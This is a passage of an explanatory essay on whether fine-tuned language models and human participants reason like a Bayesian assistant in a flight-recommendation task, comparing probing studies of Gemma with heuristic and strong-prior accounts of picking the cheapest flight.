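Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also shuffled the earlier rounds. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant did not change significantly. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The original order was also random, so a model that paid attention only to the latest round would probably score about the same on average before and after shuffling. A stronger test would count how often shuffling changed the recommendation in an individual dialogue.

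Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs using linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. The model processes text in 42 successive layers, and from about the middle layers on, the probes could recover much of the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user's preferences. The researchers measured the error by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ. For beliefs before the final round, the error was 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and 0.40 after oracle teaching. A probe that gave every possible preference the same probability would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes of the original Gemma did little better.

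A model can contain information without using it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the model's beliefs to see how its recommendations responded. For instance, they averaged the model's internal activity across the 500 training examples that most strongly suggested the user wanted low fares. They blended this average into the model's activity during a new dialogue, across eight layers and a stretch of text after the user's latest choice. If the model relies on its beliefs, this should change its recommendation exactly when a new belief about price would change the Bayesian Assistant's.

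They scored the two kinds of cases separately and averaged the results, so a model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. Across all four features, Gemma scored 0.77 after Bayesian teaching and 0.52 after oracle teaching. For the belief that the user wants low fares, the Bayesian-taught model scored 0.78. Blending in random activity of the same strength had almost no effect. These results are the best evidence that the Bayesian-taught Gemma uses something like a belief about the user, since a fixed price rule would have no such belief to change.

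Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested whether the Bayesian-taught Gemma makes good use of its beliefs. They read the beliefs with probes and used the Bayesian Assistant's procedure to choose a flight from them. These choices agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's 86% of the time, only slightly more than Gemma's 84%. For the oracle-taught model, the same substitution raised agreement from 69% to 78%. So the Bayesian-taught model loses little when it turns beliefs into recommendations, and most of its remaining error seems to lie in its beliefs. The oracle-taught model has worse beliefs and uses them less well. When they transplanted beliefs from the Bayesian-taught model into the oracle-taught one, its score on the intervention test rose from 0.52 to 0.61, still well short of 0.77.

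Gemma doesn't seem to follow the textbook procedure of updating after every round. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the connections between parts of the dialogue. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84% to 56% when they left only the connections needed for round-by-round updating, but only to 68% when they left those needed to combine all the evidence at the end. Combining the evidence at the end would still be Bayesian, because the two procedures are mathematically equivalent, but neither restricted version agreed with the Bayesian Assistant as often as the whole model did.

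Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Their evidence is limited to a single, highly structured task. Their interventions show that the beliefs affect the recommendation, but don't show how the model calculates it. Models in which the probes found more accurate beliefs didn't reliably come closer to the Bayesian Assistant from one dialogue to the next. The interventions also worked on Llama, though less well, but on Qwen they did hardly better than chance. Qwen was also poor at reporting what users want, so it may have learned a shortcut.

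### The example with three choice sets

All this evidence is much stronger than the example in which people seemed to favour the cheapest flight. The trained Gemma's perfect score there can't have come from inference alone. If the sets were the first three rounds, it had no evidence about the user in set 1, and a perfect imitation of the Bayesian Assistant would have got set 2 wrong.

A perfect score over the first three rounds is also unusual. Gemma should be right about a third of the time with no evidence, and it was right 57% of the time after one round and 76% after five. If its accuracy after two rounds was in between, and if its successes are independent, it would get all three rounds right for only about one user in eight.

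Set 3 is one hand-picked example in which people and the model differed. We can't tell from it how often people favour the cheapest flight when the model does not, or whether the model's good results come from avoiding that habit. To find out, we would need to take every round in which the evidence pointed to a more expensive flight and compare how often people and the model named the cheapest one. Qiu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

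### Tests on newer models

The eight original models in the flight study date from 2024 and early 2025. Several groups tested belief updating again in 2026, but some used models of about the same age.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. In one task, a model sees a person's film ratings one at a time, infers which of four types of viewer the person is, and predicts their rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. In a simpler task with a biased coin, small models changed their estimates too little, and larger ones often became too confident.

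In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a similar gap between beliefs and actions in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games against an opponent with a hidden strategy. Early on, their internal beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. In about 95% of games, the models would have earned more by choosing the best moves given their own beliefs.

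Models that reason at length before answering do much better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) question the assumption behind the kind of fine-tuning Qiu and colleagues used, that language models can't update their beliefs properly without it. In one test, models classified invented proteins from the results of a series of experiments. Models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but recent models that reasoned first calculated the exact posterior and stayed accurate over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

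Sun and colleagues gave several 2026 models tables of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case and a decision based on that probability. When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors with reasoning switched on. Errors appeared as the number of features grew, mostly in the probabilities rather than the decisions. Some of these errors may not have been mistakes in reasoning, because the tables didn't show how the features were related to the outcome. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers under a different but reasonable assumption about that relationship, the errors shrank.

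Results also depend on whether the model does the updating itself. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models in a simulated trial came fairly close to Bayesian updating by default, but still deviated somewhat even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) used data on real choices, including cars and beer, to compare two ways of learning what a person likes. In the first, a language model read the person's earlier choices. In the second, a language model supplied only the prior, and a separate program updated it by Bayes' rule. The first method was never significantly better, and on some datasets it was as much as 17 percentage points worse.

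None of these studies gave the flight task to a current reasoning model. The arithmetic would be easy for one that can run code, since there are only 624 profiles to check. But the flight prompt doesn't list the profiles or give a prior. It includes only the information that the user has specific, unchanging preferences and that the model has to figure them out. A reasoning model would have to make its own assumptions about what kinds of travellers exist and how common each is. If it assumed that most travellers want low fares, it would often be wrong about these simulated users at first, even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

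## The view that a one-feature rule suits scarce evidence

Qiu and colleagues count a departure from the Bayesian Assistant as a shortfall. But psychologists in one tradition hold that someone with little evidence often does well to rely on one good feature and ignore the others. They argue that weighing every feature takes effort that may not be worth it, and that it can also make predictions less accurate when there are few examples to learn from.

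### The cost of weighing everything

The economist Herbert Simon made the first argument in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He noted that a rational person in economic theory must put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know what each option will lead to, or at least how probable each result is. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex.

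Simon suggested that people simplify the problem. Someone selling a house may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out what later buyers might pay. In the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves can go in about 10²⁴ ways. Simon cut the number of variations to examine to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly winning positions.

The flight task is much smaller than chess, but the full calculation is still far more than anyone does in their head. To process the first choice, the Bayesian Assistant calculates a total for each of three flights under each of 624 profiles, or 1,872 totals. People had little more than a minute per round, so they must have used some shortcut, though not necessarily a good one. Simon wrote that people's approximations may not be the best available, even among those simple enough for them to use.

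In *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, Johnson and Payne (1985) measured the effort a shortcut saves and the accuracy it loses. They measured effort by counting the elementary steps in each way of choosing, such as reading a value or comparing two values. Payne and colleagues extended this to ten strategies, which they ran on thousands of randomly generated choice problems. They scored accuracy on a scale where picking at random gets 0 and a full weighted sum gets 1.

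No shortcut did well in every setting. When some features mattered much more than others, picking the option that was best on the most important feature scored about 0.90, with about 40% of the steps. When the features mattered about equally, adding up all the features without weighting them worked better. This scored 0.89 with about half the steps, provided that the choice sets could include options that were worse than another in every respect.

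A strict time limit could reverse the ranking of the strategies. In one environment, the weighted sum's score fell from 1 to 0.2 because time ran out before it had covered all the options. A strategy that eliminates options one feature at a time, starting with the most important, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average.

All these simulated choosers knew from the start how much each feature mattered, so the results are about saving effort, not learning what someone else wants. The flight participants could see all four features and, as far as Qiu and colleagues report, had no deadline. Effort may still have affected their choices, since Pachur (2022) found signs that weighing features can take enough effort to favour a rule without trade-offs, even when people don't have to recall the facts.

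### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, make the bolder claim that a shortcut can save effort without losing any accuracy. Their example is judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who doesn't know can use facts that hint at the answer, called cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league.

Cues differ in how often they point the right way. If we take all the pairs in which only one city has a top-league team, that city is the larger one in 87% of them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this percentage the cue's validity. Their rule, take-the-best, works as follows:

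1. If you have heard of only one of the two cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, look at the cue with the highest validity.
3. If you know that one city has the cue and don't know that the other does, choose the first city and stop.
4. Otherwise, go on to the cue with the next highest validity. If you run out of cues, guess.

For example, suppose neither city is the national capital, both have hosted a major exposition, and only one has a top-league team. Those are the three most valid cues, in order, so the rule picks the city with the team. The other city may have a university, a regional government and a stop on the intercity railway, but the rule doesn't check those cues, and checking them could not change the answer.

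Take-the-best is a lexicographic rule, but it starts with the feature that has the best record of being right, rather than the one that matters most to the chooser. To use it for a traveller, an assistant would have to find out how often the traveller had chosen the cheapest flight, the shortest flight and so on.

### The city-size contest

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine cues. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and who knew different shares of the facts about them. They ran five other methods that used every available cue on the same questions, as well as a cruder version of take-the-best that checked the cues in random order.

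| Method | How it decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | First cue that separates the cities, in order of validity | 65.8% |
| Weighted tallying | Adds up the cues in each city's favour, weighted by validity | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | Fits the best weights to the actual populations | 65.7% |
| Tallying | Counts the cues in each city's favour | 65.6% |
| Random order | First cue that separates the cities, in random order | 64.7% |
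| Weighted linear model | As weighted tallying, but subtracts cues a city lacks | 62.3% |
| Unit-weight linear model | As tallying, but subtracts cues a city lacks | 62.1% |

Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 facts per pair, out of a possible 20, and tied for first place with three more laborious methods, which gained nothing from the extra work. The two linear models did worse because they often preferred a city the person had never heard of to a familiar one with many known shortcomings. The number of cues they used had little to do with it. The gap disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein added step 1 of take-the-best to both models.

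However, the contest didn't test learning from a few examples, which the flight task requires. The simulated people lacked facts about particular cities, but take-the-best didn't have to learn the order of the cues, which came from the full set of cities. Regression even had access to the real populations.

Czerlinski, Goldstein and Gigerenzer ran a fairer test of learning in 1999. When they fitted and tested the methods on the same 83 cities, regression was right 74.3% of the time and take-the-best 74.2%. When they fitted the methods to a random half of the cities and tested them on the other half, regression fell to 71.9% and take-the-best to 72.2%. Regression lost its lead, but the margins are tiny in both tests. Half of the cities is also a large sample compared with one or two choices by a traveller.

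### Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

The usual explanation for such reversals divides a method's average error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the method leaves something out. Variance is the error that comes from learning from a small and possibly misleading sample. Ignoring a feature adds bias but removes the variance that comes from estimating how much the feature matters.

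Suppose an assistant sees a traveller rate four flights, one for each combination of a good or bad price with a good or bad duration. A good price adds 1 point to the traveller's average rating and a bad price subtracts 1. A good duration adds 0.3 points and a bad duration subtracts 0.3. Each rating also includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The assistant knows the average rating but has to estimate the effects of price and duration.

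To estimate the effect of duration, the assistant subtracts the average rating of the two long flights from that of the two short ones and halves the result. The right answer is 0.3, but the random errors give the estimate a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate will be negative about 27% of the time, and the assistant will conclude that the traveller likes long flights.

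If the assistant ignores duration, the expected squared error rises by 0.3², or 0.09. If the assistant uses the estimate, it rises by 0.5², or 0.25. Ignoring duration is therefore better, even though the traveller does care about it. With more ratings, this changes:

| Ratings seen | Method | Bias (squared) | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Price only | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 4 | Price and duration | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
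| 40 | Price only | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.115 |
| 40 | Price and duration | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two methods perform equally well at about 11 ratings. Five rounds of flight choices would fall below that number, where ignoring duration works better, although the comparison is rough because a choice among three flights gives different information from a rating.

But the assistant can shrink the estimated effect of duration instead of ignoring it or using it in full. With four ratings, multiplying the estimate by a quarter reduces the total error to about 0.32, slightly better than ignoring duration. To know how far to shrink the estimate, the assistant needs some idea of how large such effects usually are, which is the kind of information a prior contains.

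The Bayesian Assistant shrinks its estimates automatically. After set 1 in the earlier example, it gave departure time an average weight close to zero without a special rule for ignoring that feature. The bias-variance argument is therefore much weaker against Bayesian inference with a reasonable prior than against methods like ordinary regression, which use noisy estimates without shrinking them.

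*Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, a critical reply to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, makes a similar point. It argues that simple rules may approximate rational norms and that only this can explain their success. On this view, take-the-best works when ignoring the weaker cues comes close to giving them the small weight they should have. More recently, *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tries to reconcile the two sides by deriving take-the-best from uncertainty about how reliable one's own evidence is.

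### When one feature is enough

Defenders of simple rules don't claim that they always work. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's abilities as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. Gigerenzer calls a decision ecologically rational if the shortcut behind it works well in the environment where the person uses it, as Collins explains in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. So whether a one-feature rule suits the flight task depends on the flights and the users.

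One condition that favours a one-feature rule is that a single feature outweighs all the others combined, so the others can rarely change which option is best. This is uncommon among the simulated users. Every nonzero weight is either 0.5 or 1 in size, positive or negative, so no feature can matter more than twice as much as another that matters. One weight is larger than the other three combined in only 64 of the 624 profiles. Of these, 16 have just one preference, and 48 have one strong preference and one weak one. The user in the example is one of the 48.

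A one-feature rule also works better when the features tend to agree. If cheap flights were usually short and direct, someone who looked only at price would lose little. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that such overlap isn't essential, since their nine cues about cities were only weakly correlated. But Qiu and colleagues drew their flights at random, so a flight's price can't be used to predict its duration. In a real market, flights that are better on one feature may even tend to be worse on another. When Johnson and Payne removed every option that was worse than another in all respects, so that each choice involved a trade-off, some shortcuts did hardly better than chance.

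Take-the-best also requires knowing which way each cue points. The random-order version did almost as well as the original in the city contest because having a football team always counted in a city's favour. The simulated users' tastes run equally often in both directions, so an assistant has to learn the direction of each preference as well as its strength. With real travellers, an assistant would know most of the directions from common sense.

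These users therefore meet few of the conditions under which a one-feature rule does well. Only the scarcity of evidence still favours the rule, since there are at most four earlier choices to learn from. Such scarcity could justify relying on whichever feature has predicted best so far, but it gives no reason to rely on price regardless of what the user chooses.

### The record of each feature in the example

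An assistant could apply the idea behind take-the-best by keeping a record of how often each feature has picked out the user's choice, then following the feature with the best record. We can call this the best-record rule. Unlike the fixed price rule, it learns from the user. Here is what each feature would have recommended in the three choice sets, assuming again that these were the first three rounds in order:

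| Feature | Set 1 | Set 2 | Record after two sets | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | Flight 1 ✓ | Flight 2 ✓ | 2 of 2 | Flight 1 |
| Shortest duration | Flight 1 ✓ | Flight 1 ✗ | 1 of 2 | Flight 1 or 2 |
| Fewest stops | Flight 1 ✓ | Flight 3 ✗ | 1 of 2 | Flight 2 or 3 |
| Earliest departure | Flight 2 ✗ | Flight 2 ✓ | 1 of 2 | Flight 3 |

The opposite preferences, for the most expensive flight, the longest, the latest or the one with the most stops, all fail in set 1. An assistant could therefore arrive at these records without assuming anything about what travellers usually like.

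After set 1, price, duration and stops have each predicted every choice correctly, but in set 2 they point to three different flights. If people picked one of these features at random, we would expect about five recommendations for each flight. There were six for the flight that duration points to, five for the price one and four for the stops one. In set 3, only price has still predicted every earlier choice correctly, and it points to Flight 1, people's most common choice.

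The best-record rule fits these answers better than the fixed price rule, which ten people contradicted in set 2. But the comparison unfairly favors the best-record rule, which allows all three flights in set 2, so no answer there could have contradicted it. Simple guessing also predicts the same even split. Only set 3 tests the best-record rule, and six of the 15 people contradicted it there.

The result in set 3 could also be luck. Nobody recommended Flight 2, which cost $910. If everyone ruled it out and picked at random between the other two, nine or more people would have named Flight 1 about 30% of the time. Random guessing among all three flights is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only about 3% of the time.

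We also found this fit after seeing the answers, and it's easy to find others. Suppose set 2 was the first round, followed by set 1. People would then have had no evidence in set 2, which would explain the even split. Price and early departure would have had perfect records after that round, and in set 1 they favored Flights 1 and 2, which received 14 of the 15 recommendations. That fit is better than the first one, but Flight 1 was attractive on almost every count, so its popularity hardly needs a special explanation. A proper test would fix the rule in advance and apply it to all 48 users, in the order people saw the choice sets.

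### Where the rule goes wrong

Even if people did follow the best-record rule, it led them to the wrong flight in set 3, whereas the Bayesian Assistant with equal priors recommends the right one.

One reason is that two rounds are very few for judging a feature's record. A user who doesn't care about price will still choose the cheapest of three flights about a third of the time, and will do so twice in a row about one time in nine. The user in the example didn't care about price but chose the cheapest flight both times. Such a user would choose the cheapest flight five times in a row only about one time in 243. The best-record rule is therefore least reliable when evidence is scarce, which is when its defenders most want to use it.

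The other reason is that a record counts only hits and misses. In set 1, the flight the user took left only 96 minutes after the earliest one and was nearly 12 hours shorter. The best-record rule counts this as a miss for early departure like any other. The Bayesian Assistant takes account of the size of each difference, so it keeps open the possibility that the user likes early flights. Yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team, don't vary in size, so counting only hits and misses doesn't lose this information.

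A small change to the rule could avoid this mistake without weighing features against one another. Payne and colleagues tested a lexicographic rule that treats small differences as ties and moves on to the next feature. Suppose an assistant ignores differences of one step on the study's scales, which is 96 minutes for departure or $90 for price. Early departure then no longer conflicts with the user's choice in set 1, so after set 2 both early departure and price fit every choice so far. In set 3, the $280 and $370 flights tie on price, so the assistant compares departure times and picks the $370 flight, which the user actually chose.

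This success is also after the fact, and in Payne and colleagues' simulations, allowing for small differences improved on the strict rule in only one of four environments. Still, the success shows that a simple rule can reach the Bayesian Assistant's answer in set 3.

No simple rule can beat correct Bayesian inference on average over the whole population of simulated users, because the prior and the likelihood describe these users exactly. A defender can claim at most that a one-feature rule saves a lot of effort and loses little accuracy. Qiu and colleagues give accuracy figures for people, language models and the Bayesian Assistant, but not for any one-feature rule. Running the best-record rule on the same 624 users would show how much accuracy it loses, and whether people's 47% is better or worse than what one well-chosen feature can achieve.

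## The view that picking the cheapest reflects a strong prior about travellers

People may name the cheapest flight because they apply Bayes' rule to what they already know about travellers, not because they make a mistake or follow a special rule. Anyone who has bought a plane ticket knows that most travellers like low fares. Someone who starts with that expectation will often name the cheapest flight, especially in the early rounds, when they have seen few of the user's choices. On this view, the Bayesian Assistant beats people partly because it starts with the right expectations about an unusual set of users.

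### How a prior turns into a rule

Psychologists often treat simple rules and Bayesian inference as rivals. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that some well-known rules are what Bayesian inference turns into when the prior becomes infinitely strong. They start from ridge regression, a statistical method that looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

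‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + θ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²

The first part measures how badly the weights *w* fit the evidence. *X* holds the features of the options, *y* holds the ratings or choices, and the squared double bars mean that we square each miss and add the results. The second part is a penalty for moving away from a prior guess *w*₀, and θ sets the size of the penalty. In ordinary ridge regression, the prior guess for every weight is zero. In *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021) replaced the zeros with guesses based on simple rules.

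This penalty is equivalent to a prior. If errors follow a normal distribution, θ equals σ²/η², where σ is the typical size of the random errors in the evidence and η is how far the assistant expects the true weights to be from the guess. A confident assistant has a small η and therefore a large θ.

Suppose an assistant guesses that price has an effect of 1 on a traveller's ratings and duration has none. The traveller rates the four flights from the example about bias and variance, and the ratings suggest an effect of only 0.2 for price and 1 for duration. Minimising the sum gives a weighted average of the evidence and the guess, with a weight of 4 on the evidence (1 per rating) and θ on the guess. The assistant must then choose between a cheap, long flight and an expensive, short one.

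| θ | Price weight | Duration weight | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary regression) | 0.20 | 1.00 | Short flight |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.67 | Short flight |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Cheap flight |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.25 | Cheap flight |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 0.00 | Cheap flight, whatever the ratings |

The recommendation switches when θ passes 3.2. If 40 ratings showed the same effects, it would switch at 32, so an assistant with any finite θ will recommend the short flight after enough such ratings. Only an infinite θ gives the fixed rule of always picking the cheapest flight.

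### What the proofs cover

Parpart and colleagues' first proof concerns tallying, the rule that counts the features in each option's favour. They assume that the assistant knows the direction of every feature (for example, that a lower price is better) and that its prior guess for every weight is zero. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and become equal to one another. Only their relative size affects the choice between two options, so the assistant ends up counting features.

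Parpart and colleagues' proof for take-the-best needs a different prior. This prior makes the assistant ignore how the features overlap and judge each one by its own record of success, as take-the-best does. It is not a belief that one feature matters most. The assistant relies on a single feature because Parpart and colleagues added a rule that it decide by the strongest signal. If it counts the signals instead, the same prior produces tallying. The price-centred prior in the example above is closer to what the flight observation requires.

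Parpart and colleagues also tested priors of different strengths on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show how well simple rules work. A prior of intermediate strength did best on every dataset at every training size. In one dataset, on house prices, take-the-best did better than ordinary regression with 20 training cases but worse with 100. Parpart and colleagues conclude that simple rules do well because they resemble sensible priors, and that ignoring information is never the best policy when there is no need to save computation.

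How well a strong prior works, however, depends on how good its guess is. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used the same datasets and took their guesses from simple rules fitted to 50 training pairs. Their models stayed accurate however large θ was, because at worst they fell back on a sensible rule. With scrambled regression weights as the guess, the models could no longer be relied on to stay accurate at high values of θ. Guessing that travellers want low fares is sensible for real travellers, but among the simulated users who care about price, it is wrong as often as it is right.

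### When limited thinking leads to one feature

Computation takes people time and mental effort. In resource-rational analysis, an approach associated with the psychologists Lieder and Griffiths, the best way of choosing is the one that makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 analysis by Lieder and colleagues in which take-the-best can be rational when there is little time to decide.

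Binz and colleagues wanted to see whether such rules would appear without anyone building them in. They trained a neural network on many artificial problems, in each of which it saw ten pairs of options with four features, predicted which option was better, and then learned the answer. The training rewarded accuracy but penalised complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to describe the network's procedure. The result depended on what the network could know in advance:

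- When the features always came in order of importance, it put nearly all the weight on the first one.
- When a higher value was always better, it weighted all the features about equally.
- When it had neither kind of information, it gave the features different weights, as a weighted sum does.

Without the penalty, a network that knew the order tended to rely on the first feature early on but later often combined several. Relying on one feature therefore required both prior knowledge and a limit on computation.

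People behaved much as this theory predicts. Binz and colleagues asked students to guess the winners of sports contests between aliens, so that nobody could already have expectations about the features. When 28 students knew the order of importance, a one-feature rule described 23 of them best. When 24 other students knew only that higher values were better, equal weighting described all of them best. When 27 students knew neither and saw only two features, 22 were closest to the network, which combined the features. The researchers had first tried that condition with four features, but many people did little or no better than chance.

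That abandoned condition is most like the flight task, where people had to discover both the importance and the direction of four features. Any knowledge of either had to come from their own ideas about travellers. The theory predicts a price rule only for people who think price matters most. People who expect only that travellers prefer early, short, direct and cheap flights should weight all four features equally, which leads to Flight 3 in set 3. Lower totals are better, and Flight 3's scaled features add up to 0.7, compared with 1.7 for Flight 1 and 1.8 for Flight 2.

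### How strong the prior must be in set 3

Most people chose differently from the Bayesian Assistant on Set 3. If the sets are in order, seven of the 77 remaining profiles lead to the cheapest flight and 67 lead to Flight 3. An assistant that picks the user's most likely choice will pick the cheapest flight if the seven profiles together are more probable than the 67. For that to hold, each of the seven must be about ten times as probable as each of the 67 (67/7 = 9.6).

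The tenfold increase needed would raise the seven profiles' combined prior probability to only about 10%, from 1% when all profiles are equally likely. The bigger difficulty is that five of the seven describe travellers who want low fares but also prefer *more* stops, which hardly anyone would expect. The other two describe travellers who care only about a low price.

We can therefore ask which ordinary beliefs would favour the cheapest flight. In the table below, the assistant starts by ruling out some profiles and treats the rest as equally likely.

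| Belief at the start | Profiles left before set 3 | Lead to Flight 1 (cheapest) | Lead to Flight 3 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is possible | 77 | 7 | 67 | 3 |
| The user prefers low fares | 58 | 7 | 48 | 3 |
| The user strongly prefers low fares | 35 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| The user doesn't like high fares, long flights or extra stops | 48 | 2 | 45 | 1 |
| The user doesn't care about departure time | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

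To name the cheapest flight, the assistant must believe that the user cares about price and not much else. Even certainty that the user strongly prefers low fares isn't enough, because Flight 1 is only $90 cheaper than Flight 3 but leaves 16 hours later, and most users whose preferences fit the first two choices like early flights as well as low fares.

That belief doesn't have to be very strong. Suppose the assistant thinks some users care only about a low price and treats all other profiles as equally likely. The cheapest flight becomes the best guess in set 3 once it gives those users a prior probability of just over 9%. If the assistant also assumes that nobody likes high fares, long flights or extra stops, the threshold rises to about 25%. Both probabilities seem reasonable for somebody thinking of real travellers.

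The Bayesian Assistant's decision rule requires a stronger prior to pick the cheapest flight, because it chooses the flight with the highest expected total rather than the one the user is most likely to choose. Flight 3 costs only $90 more than Flight 1, so it is nearly as good for a user who cares only about price, whereas Flight 1 is much worse for a user who wants to leave early. Under this rule, each of the seven profiles must be about 36 times as probable as each of the others. If only the users who care about nothing but price are made more probable, their prior probability must be about 55%. But the participants were asked to name the flight the user would choose, so the lower figures are the fairer test.

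An assistant that starts with the same prior, a 10% probability that the user cares only about low prices, will name the cheapest flight in all three sets, as the fixed price rule does. But ten of the 15 people named a different flight in set 2, so this prior describes at most five of them.

### A belief about departure time

The last row of the table shows that an assistant can favour the cheapest flight without any special belief about price. If departure time never matters, only five profiles fit the user's first two choices. All five include a preference for low fares, because the user's choice of a 16-hour flight in set 2 is otherwise hard to explain. Three of the five lead to the cheapest flight in set 3.

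This assumption also fits people's most common answer in set 2. Under it, 51 profiles remain after set 1. Of these, 25 lead to Flight 1, five to Flight 2 and 13 to Flight 3, and eight produce ties. The assistant names Flight 1 in both set 2 and set 3, as people most often did. The assistant would seem to be following a rule about price to an observer who looked only at set 3.

This account works only under narrow assumptions, though. If the assistant averages the weights of the five profiles, as the Bayesian Assistant does, Flights 1 and 3 tie exactly. Hardly any users who ignore departure time would have taken the long flight in set 2, so that choice is also strong evidence that departure time matters to this user. The cheapest flight remains the most likely choice in set 3 only if the assistant started out at least 94% sure that the user ignores departure time.

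People who never thought about departure time would make the same recommendations as people with an extreme prior, who were 100% sure that travellers didn't care about it. But the questionnaire asked about departure time each time, so it would have been hard to overlook.

### A belief about how travellers choose

An assistant can also pick the cheapest flight with a uniform prior if it models users' choices differently. In *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019) wrote take-the-best as a probabilistic model. They assume that the person choosing looks at one feature at a time, and they use Bayes' rule to infer the order of the features and the preferred direction of each. The simple rule is therefore in the likelihood, and the priors on order and direction can be uniform.

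With four features, there are 24 possible orders and 16 combinations of directions, or 384 possible users. We can extend the model to three flights by having each user take the best flight on their most important feature and use the next feature to break ties. If users never make mistakes, 144 of the 384 fit the choice in set 1. Of these, 48 put short duration first, 48 put few stops first and 48 put low price first. After set 2, only the 48 who put low price first remain, and all of them choose the cheapest flight in set 3.

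This gives the same answers as the best-record rule, but by exact Bayesian inference. The assistant is wrong in set 3 because the simulated users choose by a weighted sum, which the participants could not have known. Peltola and colleagues also allow some choices to be random errors. Low price would then still be the most likely explanation after two rounds, but not certain.

### Can a prior explain anything?

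An obvious objection is that anyone who can choose the prior after seeing the answers can make almost any answer look Bayesian. In set 2, each of the three flights is best under some profile that fits the user's first choice, so a suitable prior can justify recommending any of them. The only recommendation in the example that no prior over the 624 profiles could justify is Flight 2 in set 3. Nobody recommended it, but it cost $910, so this is only weak support for the theory.

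Researchers can answer this objection by establishing the prior before they look at the recommendations. One way is to have a model learn what to expect from many realistic problems, which *Meta-learned models of cognition* describes as removing the need to specify people's expectations in advance. For air travel, a researcher could estimate the prior from real bookings and fix it before predicting what assistants will recommend.

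Binz and colleagues adjusted the complexity penalty to fit each student's choices, which gave their theory some of the flexibility that critics complain about. But the students whose choices fitted a simpler procedure also answered faster. This gives the theory some independent support, because the researchers had not used response times to fit the penalty.

The most direct way to find out someone's prior is to ask. Qiu and colleagues asked two language models, before any interaction with a user, what that user would prefer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers favoured cheap, short and early flights. Gemma 2 9B's answers showed no expected preference on most features, apart from a moderate one for fewer stops. If Gemma often picked the cheapest flight, its stated prior would not explain why, although Qiu and colleagues warn that a model's stated prior may differ from the one it uses.

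The human participants stated their expectations in the first questionnaire, but the appendix doesn't give those ratings. If the prior view is right, the people who named the cheapest flight in set 3 started out expecting the user to care about price and little else. Their ratings for departure time should be at or near 3, the answer for no strong preference. These matter at least as much as their price ratings, since the table of beliefs shows that a low rating for price alone would not be enough.

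Even those ratings would record a prior imperfectly. They describe one feature at a time, so they can't express a belief such as "there's a one in four chance that this person cares only about price, and otherwise it could be anything". They also don't show how sure people were. A better questionnaire would describe several kinds of traveller and ask how likely each one is.

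## How studies detect one-feature choice and how often they find it

The views differ on whether people who name the cheapest flight look only at the price, or consider everything and seem to follow price only because of a strong prior. Psychologists have met the same problem in other tasks, and address it by fitting rival rules to each person's choices, recording which information people look up, and building choice sets for which the rules predict different choices.

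### What a percentage can hide

In the third set of the flight example, nine of 15 people (60%) named the cheapest flight. Suppose a large group produced the same percentage in every round. That could happen because 60% of the people always name the cheapest flight and the rest never do, or because everyone names it 60% of the time. Over five rounds, 60% of people would name the cheapest flight every time in the first case, compared with 8% in the second (0.6⁵), where nobody follows the fixed price rule.

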